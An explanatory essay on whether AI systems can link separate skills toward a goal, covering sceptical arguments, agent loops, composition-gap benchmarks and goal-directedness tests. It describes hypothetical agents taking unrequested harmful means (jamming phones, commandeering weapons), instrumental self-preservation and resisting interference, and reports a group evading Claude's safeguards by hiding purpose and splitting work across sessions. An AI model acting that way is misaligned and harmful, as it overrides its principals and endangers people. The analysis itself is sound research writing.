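# Context and purpose as limits on AI: can a system link separate skills toward a goal?

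## The argument and the claims inside it

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe assume that one system could combine many different abilities to pursue a single goal. It would have to break into computers, mislead people and acquire money or equipment, in an order that served the goal. Some critics reject that assumption. They accept that AI systems have impressive skills, sometimes better than any human's, but doubt that anything in the systems links those skills into a course of action.

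Suppose an AI system can break codes and guide missiles. To use these two skills in an attack, it would have to recognise that breaking a code would give it access to a military network, that it could reach the missiles through that network, and that launching them would serve some aim. A critic can grant both skills and still deny that the system has the context to see the connection or the purpose to act on it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of published risk classifications, includes a scenario in which an AI system does link such skills, hacking into control systems and military hardware to commandeer weapons.

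Nir Eisikovits (2023), a philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, put the sceptical case in a few sentences in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*. He was responding to a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He was also responding to two stories. In the famous one, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system tasked with making as many paper clips as possible destroys factories and causes car accidents to get raw material. In the other, a system tasked with booking a table at a popular restaurant shuts down cellular networks and traffic lights so that other diners cannot get one.

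Eisikovits called this science fiction. He wrote that existing AI applications "execute specific tasks rather than making broad judgments", and that no system of the time came close to choosing a goal, working out the subordinate goals that lead to it and planning how to reach them, as the stories require. Separately, he also argued that AI had no autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure to do that kind of damage.

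He still worried about voice-cloning fraud and biased loan decisions, and most of all that people who hand their judgements to algorithms will slowly lose the ability to judge. His claim was about how far the technology had come by the summer of 2023. He did not argue that machines could never plan, so later advances could make his claim out of date.

### Goals and subordinate goals

In the restaurant story, suppose you ask an assistant to get you a table for Friday evening. Getting the table is the assistant's assigned goal, because a person gave it. To reach it, the assistant has to find the restaurant's booking page, check when you finish work and perhaps open an account on a booking site. These are instrumental goals, which the assistant pursues only because they help it reach something else. A final goal is one that somebody pursues for its own sake. Yours may be to spend an evening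 with an old friend, in which case even getting the table is instrumental.

"Assigned" describes who set a goal, while "final" and "instrumental" describe why it is pursued. So a goal can be instrumental without anyone having assigned it. For example, a system asked to book a restaurant table might open an account on the booking site, though nobody asked it to. That is harmless, but jamming other diners' phones would also be an unrequested means of getting the table.

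The catastrophic arguments therefore don't require a machine that hates people. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference because these help with almost any objective. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write more cautiously that resources and continued operation could acquire instrumental value for a system, depending on the system and its constraints. The evidence so far is thin. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", their label for findings that point toward a property but come from studies with serious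 limitations.

### How an agent works

Eisikovits was writing about the AI of 2023, such as ChatGPT writing student essays and software recommending whom to hire or who should get a loan. These systems take an input and return an output, and a person does whatever comes next. A chatbot could have drafted a polite message to the restaurant, but you would have linked the steps yourself by sending it, reading the answer, and going back to the chatbot to ask about the waiting list.

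An agent moves the linking of skills into software. It is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and chooses its next action. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes agency as a capacity, lacking in passive AI systems, to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the usual parts of an agent: a model, tools such as a web browser, some form of memory, and the code that connects them. The report calls the tools and code "scaffolding". Another common term, "harness", means the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and feeds results back to it.

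With the restaurant booking, the loop would run roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model a text that contains the assigned goal, a description of the available tools and any notes from earlier work.
2. The model produces text in return. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, for instance to open the booking page.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The page shows nothing free before nine o'clock.
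4. The model receives the longer text and produces the next request, perhaps to look in your calendar and see whether nine would suit you.
5. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished, the harness reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person stops it.

The model need not change between steps. The plan is carried in the growing text, whose length is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When a task outgrows the window, the harness has to drop or summarise older material, or store notes in a file and bring them back later. Any detail lost in this process is also lost from the plan.

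Context, as distinct from the context window, means the facts about a situation that bear on what to do in it, including who is affected and what the rules allow. A larger window does not guarantee a better grasp of those facts. For example, an agent may book a table at an oyster bar even though its window contains an email about your friend's shellfish allergy.

So the description of AI as something that executes a specific task and stops no longer fits the systems that matter most to the argument. That does not mean the loop yields good plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, notes that a website pop-up could derail an agent's whole task. It also judges that systems at the time could not use several capabilities in sequence over long periods in real-world environments. Eisikovits had written something similar, but the report treats the limitation as a matter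 of degree and expects the relevant capabilities to keep improving.

### Four claims

Someone who says that AI lacks the context and purpose to combine its skills may mean any of four things, each of which would prevent something different if it were true.

The claim may be that a system cannot combine skills it learned separately. Such a system could decrypt a message or compute a trajectory, but could not do a task that required both. If this is true, any harm that requires several skills also requires a person to combine them. A system could still do considerable harm with a single skill. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that AI able to hack computers or create bioweapons would be dangerous even if it could not iron a shirt.

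The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* offers a more careful version of this claim. It observes that skill at one kind of task often predicts ability at similar tasks in people but not in AI, and that a system that outdoes humans at advanced mathematics may fail an elementary school problem. This is a good reason not to infer either success or failure on a combined task from success on its parts, so the question has to be tested by experiment.

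A sceptic may instead mean that a system cannot keep to one goal over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a ten-step task about 90 per cent of the time, a hundred-step task about 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand-step task almost never. These figures hold only if the agent never repairs a mistake, and an agent that sees the results of its actions sometimes can. Where the claim holds, it rules out long campaigns that run without supervision. It does not rule out short attacks, or long ones in which a person occasionally checks and corrects the agent.

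The point may instead be that a system cannot identify what matters in a situation. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) makes this argument about nuclear decisions. Nuclear crises are rare, so there is little training data, and each one depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. A system that learned from other kinds of crisis is therefore more likely to miss or misread the signals. In the missile illustration, such a system might decrypt ten thousand messages and fail to identify the one that mattered.

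A poor grasp of context would prevent deliberate schemes that depend on reading a situation correctly, but it makes harmful mistakes more likely. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers who are sceptical of extinction scenarios, argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that if militaries built AI into autonomous nuclear strike technology, drastic accidents would be more likely with flawed, not-so-intelligent systems than with superintelligent ones. A system's grasp of context can also be uneven. The agent in the restaurant story understands telephone networks very well but ignores everyone else who needs a telephone.

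The remaining possibility is that a system has no purpose of its own. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, has defended something close to this view in a paper. If this view is right, no AI system will ever set out to launch a missile for reasons of its own. But an assigned goal could still start the whole loop, and the system could still form harmful instrumental goals that nobody assigned. The restaurant agent, for example, could come up with jamming the phones as a bad way of carrying out your request, without having any desires of its own.

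### When a person supplies the purpose

A case from September 2026 is unusually close to the missile illustration. Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, pointed to a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, about a group in northern Yemen with three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range above 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human engineers to develop the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. It ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, one to do research, and one to review the code.

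*America Built the AI Engine. Our Enemies Are Using It Against Us* (2026), from the partisan American outlet PJ Media, reproduces a longer extract that includes the outcome. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed its whole intent. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

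Claude contributed no purpose here and didn't need to. Its lack of context protected no one. The group deliberately withheld that context, since a system given the software's purpose would have been more likely to refuse. But people divided the work and assigned the roles, so the case is poor evidence that an AI system could have joined the pieces alone, and the only account of it is Anthropic's. The case does support Sienicki and Sienicki's general point that human misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy.

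### Access to physical systems

Eisikovits's other reason, the lack of access to infrastructure, is a limit in an AI system's surroundings, so it belongs apart from the four claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that a loss of human control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also separates capabilities from propensities, meaning how often and why systems use their capabilities. Combining skills, keeping to a goal and understanding a situation are capabilities, while having a purpose of one's own bears on propensity. Access is part of the environment and can change quickly without any change to the model.

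Richards and colleagues argue mainly that AI depends on people for energy, chips and networks, and that it cannot physically hunt anyone. To kill on a large scale, they say, it would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, and people would have many chances to withhold that control. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) adds figures from the historian Alex Wellerstein on the Manhattan Project, which cost almost $2 billion. The laboratory at Los Alamos, with its famous physicists, accounted for 4 per cent of that cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent.

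The philosopher Toby Ord replies, as reported in The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, that hackers, scammers and computer viruses have already broken into important systems, and that a virus has no body. This seems right, but it applies better to equipment that already exists and is on a network than to equipment that somebody would first have to build. Missiles also have their own launch safeguards.

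People also give AI systems access, with no break-in needed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the United States Central Command used Claude in a military operation, Operation Epic Fury, through Palantir's software platform, Maven Smart System. This use falls well short of control over a weapon, but people chose to put the model there, and similar decisions could give it more access even if its abilities don't improve.

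## Tests of whether models can combine skills they have separately

The claim about combining skills is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers can measure a model on each skill alone, give it a task that needs several of them together, and see whether it does worse than its scores on the separate skills predict.

### The composition gap

The composition gap is the shortfall between a model's success on a combined task and the success expected from its performance on the parts. Suppose a model reads photographed menus correctly 90 per cent of the time and, given a correct menu, adds up a bill correctly 90 per cent of the time. If its reading mistakes are unrelated to its arithmetic mistakes, it should correctly work out the cost of dinner for two from a photographed menu 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If it succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, the composition gap is 21 percentage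 points, which mistakes in the separate skills don't explain.

The figure of 81 per cent is correct only if the two kinds of mistake are independent. If the model tends to make both on the same menus, perhaps because those menus are very long, the expected score could be as high as 90 per cent. If it never makes both on the same menu, the expected score is 80 per cent. A score of 60 per cent is therefore lower than expected in every case, but a score of 80 per cent could be as much as ten points below the expected score or equal to it.

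The expected score also falls as a task requires more skills. If a task needs six independent skills and a model succeeds at each 90 per cent of the time, it should complete about 53 per cent of such tasks, so a model that completes half of them may have hardly any gap. A low score on a complicated task is therefore weak evidence that a model can't combine skills, unless someone has also measured each skill separately.

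Researchers tend to use rougher comparisons than this product. Some compare how well a model normally does on a task with how well it does when they split the task for it. Others compare its accuracy on a kind of question asked alone with its accuracy on the same kind inside a longer task. Because the comparisons differ, a five-point gap in one study may not mean the same as a five-point gap in another.

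### More combinations than anyone has written down

A model may do well on a combined task because it has seen that combination before. In 2023 Dingli Yu, Simran Kaur and colleagues published Skill-Mix, a test in which a model must write a short text that uses several skills picked at random. There are so many possible combinations that the model is unlikely to have seen most of them in training.

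A list of 100 skills, for example, has 4,950 possible pairs and about 75 million possible sets of five, and each set can be combined with many different topics. Most of those combinations cannot have appeared in the training text, so a model that can combine randomly chosen sets of five skills must be doing something other than recalling examples.

*Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that single skills are abundant in training text but complex combinations are scarce. It cites Skill-Mix as evidence that performance drops sharply when a model has to coordinate several skills. Skill-Mix can therefore be used as evidence both that models combine skills in ways they have not seen and that they get worse at it as the number of skills grows.

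Skill-Mix does not require the skills it combines to depend on each other. For example, a paragraph can contain a metaphor and an unrelated syllogism. This limitation matters for the argument about catastrophic risk because the skills in the missile illustration form a chain, in which the decrypted message must contain something required for the next step. Later tests include this kind of dependence between skills.

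### Reading a picture and reasoning about it

The skills in Skill-Mix, such as rhetoric, logic and common sense, also overlap. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune, 2025) separates skills more cleanly by testing models that accept both images and text. Each of its three tasks needs one visual skill followed by one textual skill. In one, the model solves a written problem shown only as a picture. In another, it counts objects in a photograph. In the third, it identifies playing cards and then sorts them or adds up their values.

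The researchers ran each task in two ways. In the direct version, the model answers the question from the picture. In the cascaded version, the model turns the picture into text in one call, then answers the question from that text in a second call. The gap is cascaded accuracy minus direct accuracy. Since both versions use the same model, a positive gap means that it had the skills but didn't make the best use of them together.

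On the written problems, all seven models did better when the task was split for them. LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B improved the most, from 18.93 to 41.12 per cent, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B barely improved, from 89.45 to 89.84 per cent. The card game that involved adding was harder for some models. Llama 3.2 11B scored 11.3 per cent when it answered directly and 44.2 per cent in two steps.

A model may show a small gap because it learned the combined task in training, not because it is good at combining skills. Ontalvilla and colleagues found that the Molmo models had trained on pictures of maths problems, and the Qwen models on invoices, forms and tables. The card games were probably less familiar, and the gap was wider on them for some of the same models, although Qwen2.5-VL-72B still lost less than one point on average.

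The method can also mislead in the other direction. Molmo-7B scored about 59 per cent at counting objects directly but only about 25 per cent in two steps. The two-step method forced it to count from a written list, which it did correctly only 38 per cent of the time even when the list was correct.

The researchers used seven open models because they needed to know what each had trained on. None is close to the leading models today, but the comparison itself is less dated. In the cascaded version, a person decided how to divide the task, and a few lines of software carried the result from one half to the other. A harness can do the same for an agent, so a model with a large composition gap in a single answer may have a much smaller one as part of an agent.

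### Switching skills in the middle of a task

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with more recent models and many more skills. It covers 558 skills from nine domains, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. The researchers had a language model rewrite existing questions with known answers as steps in one scenario, with each step needing a different kind of skill from the one before. Each task has between two and ten steps. A task might begin with a mathematical derivation, use the result to plan a schedule, and then use the schedule to decide which information to extract from a document.

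For comparison, each model also answered multi-step questions that used a single skill throughout. That makes it less likely that any drop comes merely from having more than one step. These are some of the averages across coding, logic, mathematics, planning and science:

| Model | One skill throughout (%) | Mixed skills (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 76.3 | −5.4 |
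| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 68.2 | −4.6 |
| o4-mini | 59.1 | 52.2 | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9 | 19.9 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.7 | 26.0 | −7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4 | 15.8 | −12.6 |

All twelve models in the study lost accuracy on average. The strongest lost the least, and the gap is even wider relative to each model's original accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 lost about a seventeenth of its accuracy, while Qwen3-4B lost nearly half. Accuracy fell most on planning questions. GPT-5.5 dropped from 58.2 to 44.5 per cent on these, while its coding score did not fall.

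He and colleagues also measured which switches between skills are hard. For each pair of skills, they calculated "skill entropy" by dividing a reference model's average accuracy on the two alone by its accuracy when one followed the other, with a small constant added to both figures to steady the ratio. A value near 1 means the switch barely lowers accuracy, and a higher value means it lowers accuracy more. The order matters, so switching from mathematics to planning can be harder or easier than the reverse. The hardest switch was from planning to extracting information. Science questions were easy on their own but among the hardest to switch into or out of.

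The most common failure was to keep using the skill from the previous step. In one case, a model that had just finished a geometry calculation was asked for a long passage of creative writing, but it did more mathematics and gave a short number. Even among the strongest models, choosing the wrong skill for a step roughly halved the accuracy on that step. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points to the same difficulty when models had to learn a combined task from examples in the prompt. Success depended on recognising that the task was a combination and matching each skill to the right step.

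These scores are per step, so 70.7 per cent is the share of steps Claude Opus 4.7 got right, not the share of tasks it completed. A ten-step task with seven correct answers still counts as 70 per cent. If every step needed the previous answer, one early mistake should spoil all the later steps, and accuracy should fall by much more than the four or five points seen here, unless the mistakes cluster in a few tasks. A model could therefore probably often get a later step right despite an earlier error. This makes the study good evidence about switching between skills, but weaker evidence about chains in which each step depends on the one before.

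### Agents that chain tools

Agents have to make those links through actions, where a bad result from one tool becomes the input to the next. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 126 tasks that involve repetitive work, such as collecting several kinds of data about each of five items. The agent could save a successful sequence of tool calls as a small program, called a "skill" in the paper, and reuse it.

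The instructions told agents that they could do this, but the agents had to find the useful sequences themselves. Most models benefited. GPT-5.2 completed 87 per cent of the tasks without saved programs and 90 per cent with them. On the tasks it completed both ways, it used 79 per cent fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) with saved programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 94 to 96 per cent of tasks completed. The weakest model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, stayed at 44 per cent.

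When the saved programs could call other saved programs, GPT-5.2 fell from 90 to 79 per cent, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 96. One failure involved an encyclopedia of dog breeds. A low-level program fetched the profile of a rare breed and returned it with some fields empty. The program above it could only handle text in those fields, so it crashed, and the program compiling the encyclopedia failed too. Each program had worked on the cases the agent had tried. This is an ordinary software bug that human programmers also make, but it shows how two working parts can fail together when one passes the other data it can't handle.

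*SkillCraft* shows that models from late 2025 could assemble tool sequences, check them and reuse them on new material, with success rates above 90 per cent for the best models. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they have only isolated skills. However, *SkillCraft* doesn't measure a composition gap, because it has no separate score for each part.

Models do less well on larger tasks. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built simulated workplaces for seven kinds of business, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. They joined small jobs into big ones, so that a later job might need the results of two earlier ones, compete with them for the same resources, or force the agent to redo finished work when something changed. They measured a task's size by the number of tokens that passed through the tools in a reference solution, which was at most 64,000 in the smallest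 group and about a million in the largest.

Five models from 2026 attempted 1,050 tasks each. On average, they completed 90.4 per cent of the individual goals in the smallest tasks and 46.8 per cent in the largest. They completed every goal in a task less often. Between the smallest and largest tasks, the rate of full completion fell from 90.0 to 52.4 per cent for Grok 4.6, from 74.8 to 26.2 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 78.6 to 8.1 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 51.4 to 1.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

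Some of this is plainly a failure to combine skills. In the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8 per cent of the individual goals but completed none of the tasks. In the social media workplace, agents sometimes ran a script correctly and submitted its exact output, but the next stage rejected it, often because the output came from the wrong past record or ignored how many messages an audience was already receiving. The rejection rate for submissions that matched the script's output rose from 3.4 per cent in the smallest tasks to 16.5 per cent in the largest.

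These figures don't show how much of the 43.6-point decline, from 90.4 to 46.8 per cent, is a composition gap. Liu and colleagues did not report how well each model did the same small jobs in isolation, and bigger tasks had both more jobs and more connections between them. Even if a model joined the jobs perfectly, its success on whole tasks would fall as mistakes added up over more steps, so the full decline can't be counted as a composition gap.

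### Training on combinations

A gap between how well models use skills separately and how well they combine them could come from a fixed limit of language models or from a lack of practice. If the cause is a lack of practice, training on combined tasks should narrow the gap, and it is better to test this on combinations that the training did not include.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct comparison in *CompoWorld*. They built simulated versions of 448 online services, such as email, calendars and databases, and combined them into tasks. An agent might have to find overdue tickets in a database, look up the required response in a manual, and email the right people. There are about 147 billion ways to choose five of these services, so they could create an almost unlimited number of new combinations. This is the same arithmetic as in Skill-Mix, applied here to training.

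They then trained two copies of the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 1,000 worked examples each. The first copy's examples each used a single environment, while the second copy's combined several services. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that cross several applications, the untrained model completed 10.33 per cent of tasks, the single-environment copy 12.83 per cent and the combined-services copy 33.33 per cent. On a test of banking customer support, the untrained model scored 10.65 per cent, the single-environment copy 9.62 per cent and the combined-services copy 17.53 per cent, so single-environment training didn't help there.

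Practice at combining skills seems to have had a large effect. The combined examples were also more complex and more varied, though, so some of the improvement may have come from harder practice of any kind. Even after further training, the final version of the model completed only 32.33 per cent of the AutomationBench tasks. When the researchers gave partial credit for each requirement it met, its average across business areas was 72.68 per cent, which suggests that it usually met most of a task's requirements but missed at least one.

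He and colleagues also trained small models on their mixed tasks, which raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score from 34.4 to 68.4 per cent. Training that rewarded only correct answers brought the model to 58.8 per cent, and an additional reward for planning the right sequence of skills added the other 9.6 points. After training, the model scored higher on mixed tasks than it had originally scored on single skills. It must therefore have improved at the skills themselves as well, so the doubling overstates how much the gap between single-skill and mixed tasks narrowed.

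Ontalvilla and colleagues had less success with models that combine images and text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B, continuing its training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning on the card-adding game raised its direct score from 11.3 to 71.9 per cent, well above the 44.2 it had reached with the task split in two. Fine-tuning on school maths problems raised its direct score only from 63.59 to 66.87 per cent, far below the 81.05 it had reached in two steps. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks, but not reliably. After fine-tuning on counting objects, the model's score on the card-adding game fell to 1.3 per cent.

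Wei and colleagues trained models on 4,000 artificial examples that each combined several related skills. Models that could already follow instructions gained only 0.3 to 2.1 points on a test of complex requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.2 on that test with no extra training, 36.3 after training on the combined examples, and only 5.0 after training on 52,000 ordinary instructions instead. Wei and colleagues suggest that a lot of single-skill practice may make a model forget how to combine skills. The quality of the ordinary data could also explain the drop.

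These studies mostly use worked examples. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Can a model learn to combine skills this way, without being shown how? For example, a model may know two functions, f and g, and still have to learn to compute f(g(x)), which means applying g to x and then applying f to the result. If g doubles a number and f adds three, then f(g(5)) is 13.

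Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues reported in 2025, in a paper whose title begins *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that a model can learn to combine basic skills through reinforcement learning if it already has each of them. *Select and Improve* (2026) reported a different result with chains of algebra problems, where the answer to one problem feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains made one version of the model better at longer and harder chains. That version had seen worked examples of two-part chains beforehand. The same training did not improve another version, which had practised the same kinds of problem separately but had never seen a chain.

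*Select and Improve* acknowledges the conflict. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens occasional successes, so it has nothing to strengthen in a model that never solves a chain. If so, the two results could both be right, for models with different starting abilities. The question is still open. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) notes that researchers know much less about how reinforcement learning affects composition than about how worked examples or prompts do.

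Both results show models getting better at combining skills, but they differ on how much help a model needs to start. This difference has only a limited effect on the argument about AI risk, because developers can easily supply a few worked examples.

### Capabilities that a model has and does not use

A model that has each skill separately but fails at the combined task may lack the ability to combine them, or it may be able to do each part well within the larger task and just not do so. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Google DeepMind, set out to measure this second possibility in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the capabilities it has to reach the goal it was given, and treat it as separate from how well the model performs. A weak model that does its best can be fully goal-directed,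 unlike a strong one that takes shortcuts.

To measure it they compare three results on the same task:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (full-capability result − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. The random result comes from choosing actions at random. The full-capability result is the best that an agent with the same relevant capabilities could achieve if it used them fully. A score of 1 means the model used its relevant capabilities fully, 0 means it did as well as chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's capabilities.

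Nobody can observe the full-capability result directly, so Everitt and colleagues infer it from subtasks. All their tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In Information Gathering, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It isn't given the heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. The measurements are noisy, with a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, and the model is told this in its instructions.

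In the subtask, the model only estimates the height of one block. The researchers record how far off its estimates are. They then simulate, 10,000 times, an agent that makes errors of the same size for every block and builds a tower from the two that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully in the full task as in the subtask.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated agent's towers average 17, and the model's average 16.5. The model improves on random pairs by 1.5 centimetres and the simulated agent by 2, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. This means the model achieved only three quarters of the improvement over chance that it could have.

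The other three main tasks work in the same way with more subtasks. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. Separate tests measure whether it can list the possible arrangements (there are only 15 for five blocks), work out their heights and pick the best. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by something random, and a 20 per cent chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears in the reply. The Combined Task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

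The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even the top two seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined Task, but the shortfall was too small to be certain. Several models used their capabilities fully on Cognitive Effort. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was their only task, but they did no better on Plan and Execute than models that were worse at building, so their goal-directedness was lower. The other three models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

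The models were weakest at gathering information because they stopped measuring too soon. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error of one measurement is 0.8 centimetres, which is about the average difference between neighbouring heights when there are five blocks. A single reading of each block will therefore often put them in the wrong order. Averaging sixteen readings per block would cut the error to about 0.2 centimetres and take only extra steps.

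In one attempt at the Combined Task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each one several times. It then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built towers that were not the best possible.

Everitt and colleagues found that the increasing length of the text did not explain the drop in performance. Not every subtask was affected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built towers just as well at the end of Plan and Execute as they did when building was tested on its own. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on Information Gathering when instructed to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level its measuring ability allowed.

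The researchers suggest a less worrying explanation for the missing effort, which is that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that takes one measurement and moves on may be following that training, even if the tower turns out worse. The measure covers only the goal in the instructions, and it doesn't show what, if anything, inside the model represents a goal.

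The method also depends on the model understanding how the parts of the task fit together, since otherwise poor planning would look like a lack of effort. According to the records, the models nearly always understood that they had to measure first and stack later. In three of the four tasks, though, they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The method also assumes that small tasks require less persistence than large ones, which seems reasonable for blocks but may not hold for other tasks.

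All eight models are old. The researchers also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer and have since become standard, but had to leave them out because they kept inventing the simulated world's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about systems of late 2026. Newer models do show a hint of the same behaviour, however. In the largest tasks of *SkillHorizon*, 54.0 per cent of the failed final answers came from agents that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had over half of their allowed tool calls left. In the smallest tasks the figure was 2.4 per cent. Calculating a goal-directedness score from these results would require a separate measure of what the agents could do.

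### From a gap to an inability

If AI could not combine skills, a model would do no better than chance on combined tasks, however good it was at the separate parts. A composition gap above zero shows only that a model does worse when it has to combine skills, as a translator might make a few more mistakes while also taking notes. Claude Opus 4.7 loses 4.3 points when it has to switch between skills, but it still scores 70.7 per cent.

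The failures in *SkillHorizon* look more like an inability, because all five models failed every one of the largest research and manufacturing tasks. But Grok 4.6 completed 189 of the 210 smallest tasks. Each of the seven workplaces had 30 of these, so it must have completed at least nine in research and nine in manufacturing. It could therefore combine the skills this work requires, but couldn't keep doing so as the amount of work and the number of connections grew.

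How much protection the composition gap offers depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An agent that succeeds one time in five has about a 67 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, so the gap offers little protection if the agent can retry unnoticed. It offers much more if the first failure raises an alarm or destroys the equipment.

The tests all tell the model what the combined task is, a gap that favours the sceptic. He and colleagues ask their questions in order, Liu and colleagues supply written procedures along with the tools, and in every case someone has made sure that a solution exists. In the missile illustration, nobody tells the system that a broken code and a military network are related. A model may be very good at combining skills when given a joint task and still fail to notice, unprompted, that two of its skills would be useful together.

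## Keeping to one goal through long tasks

An agent can combine its skills well and still fail at a long task. The agent described earlier, which gets 99 steps in 100 right and never repairs a mistake, completes about 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks. One that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right would complete about 90 per cent of them.

A test of single steps would hardly distinguish these two agents, since one scores 99 per cent and the other 99.9. Yet the first has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and the second a task of about 693. Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues pointed out in a 2025 paper, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, that progress on short questions can seem to level off while the length of task a model can complete is still growing quickly.

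Repairing mistakes has much the same effect as avoiding them. Suppose the weaker agent still gets one step in 100 wrong, but notices and fixes nine of every ten mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, so its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. But an agent needs feedback to repair its mistakes. An agent that writes code gets an error message when the code crashes, whereas one that has offended a supplier may never learn why the supplier stopped replying. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as paying the wrong account.

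Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributed newer models' ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. They also found that agents had trouble in messy settings without clear feedback, as you would expect if long tasks depend heavily on correcting mistakes.

### Measuring length in human time

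Researchers can count the steps in a simulated attack on a computer network, but most work doesn't divide into steps that everyone would agree on. Kwa and several of his co-authors work at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing.

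METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates with new measurements, explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate. It then runs the agent on each task six times, checks the runs for reward hacking, and fits a curve to the results:

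success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives 80 per cent.

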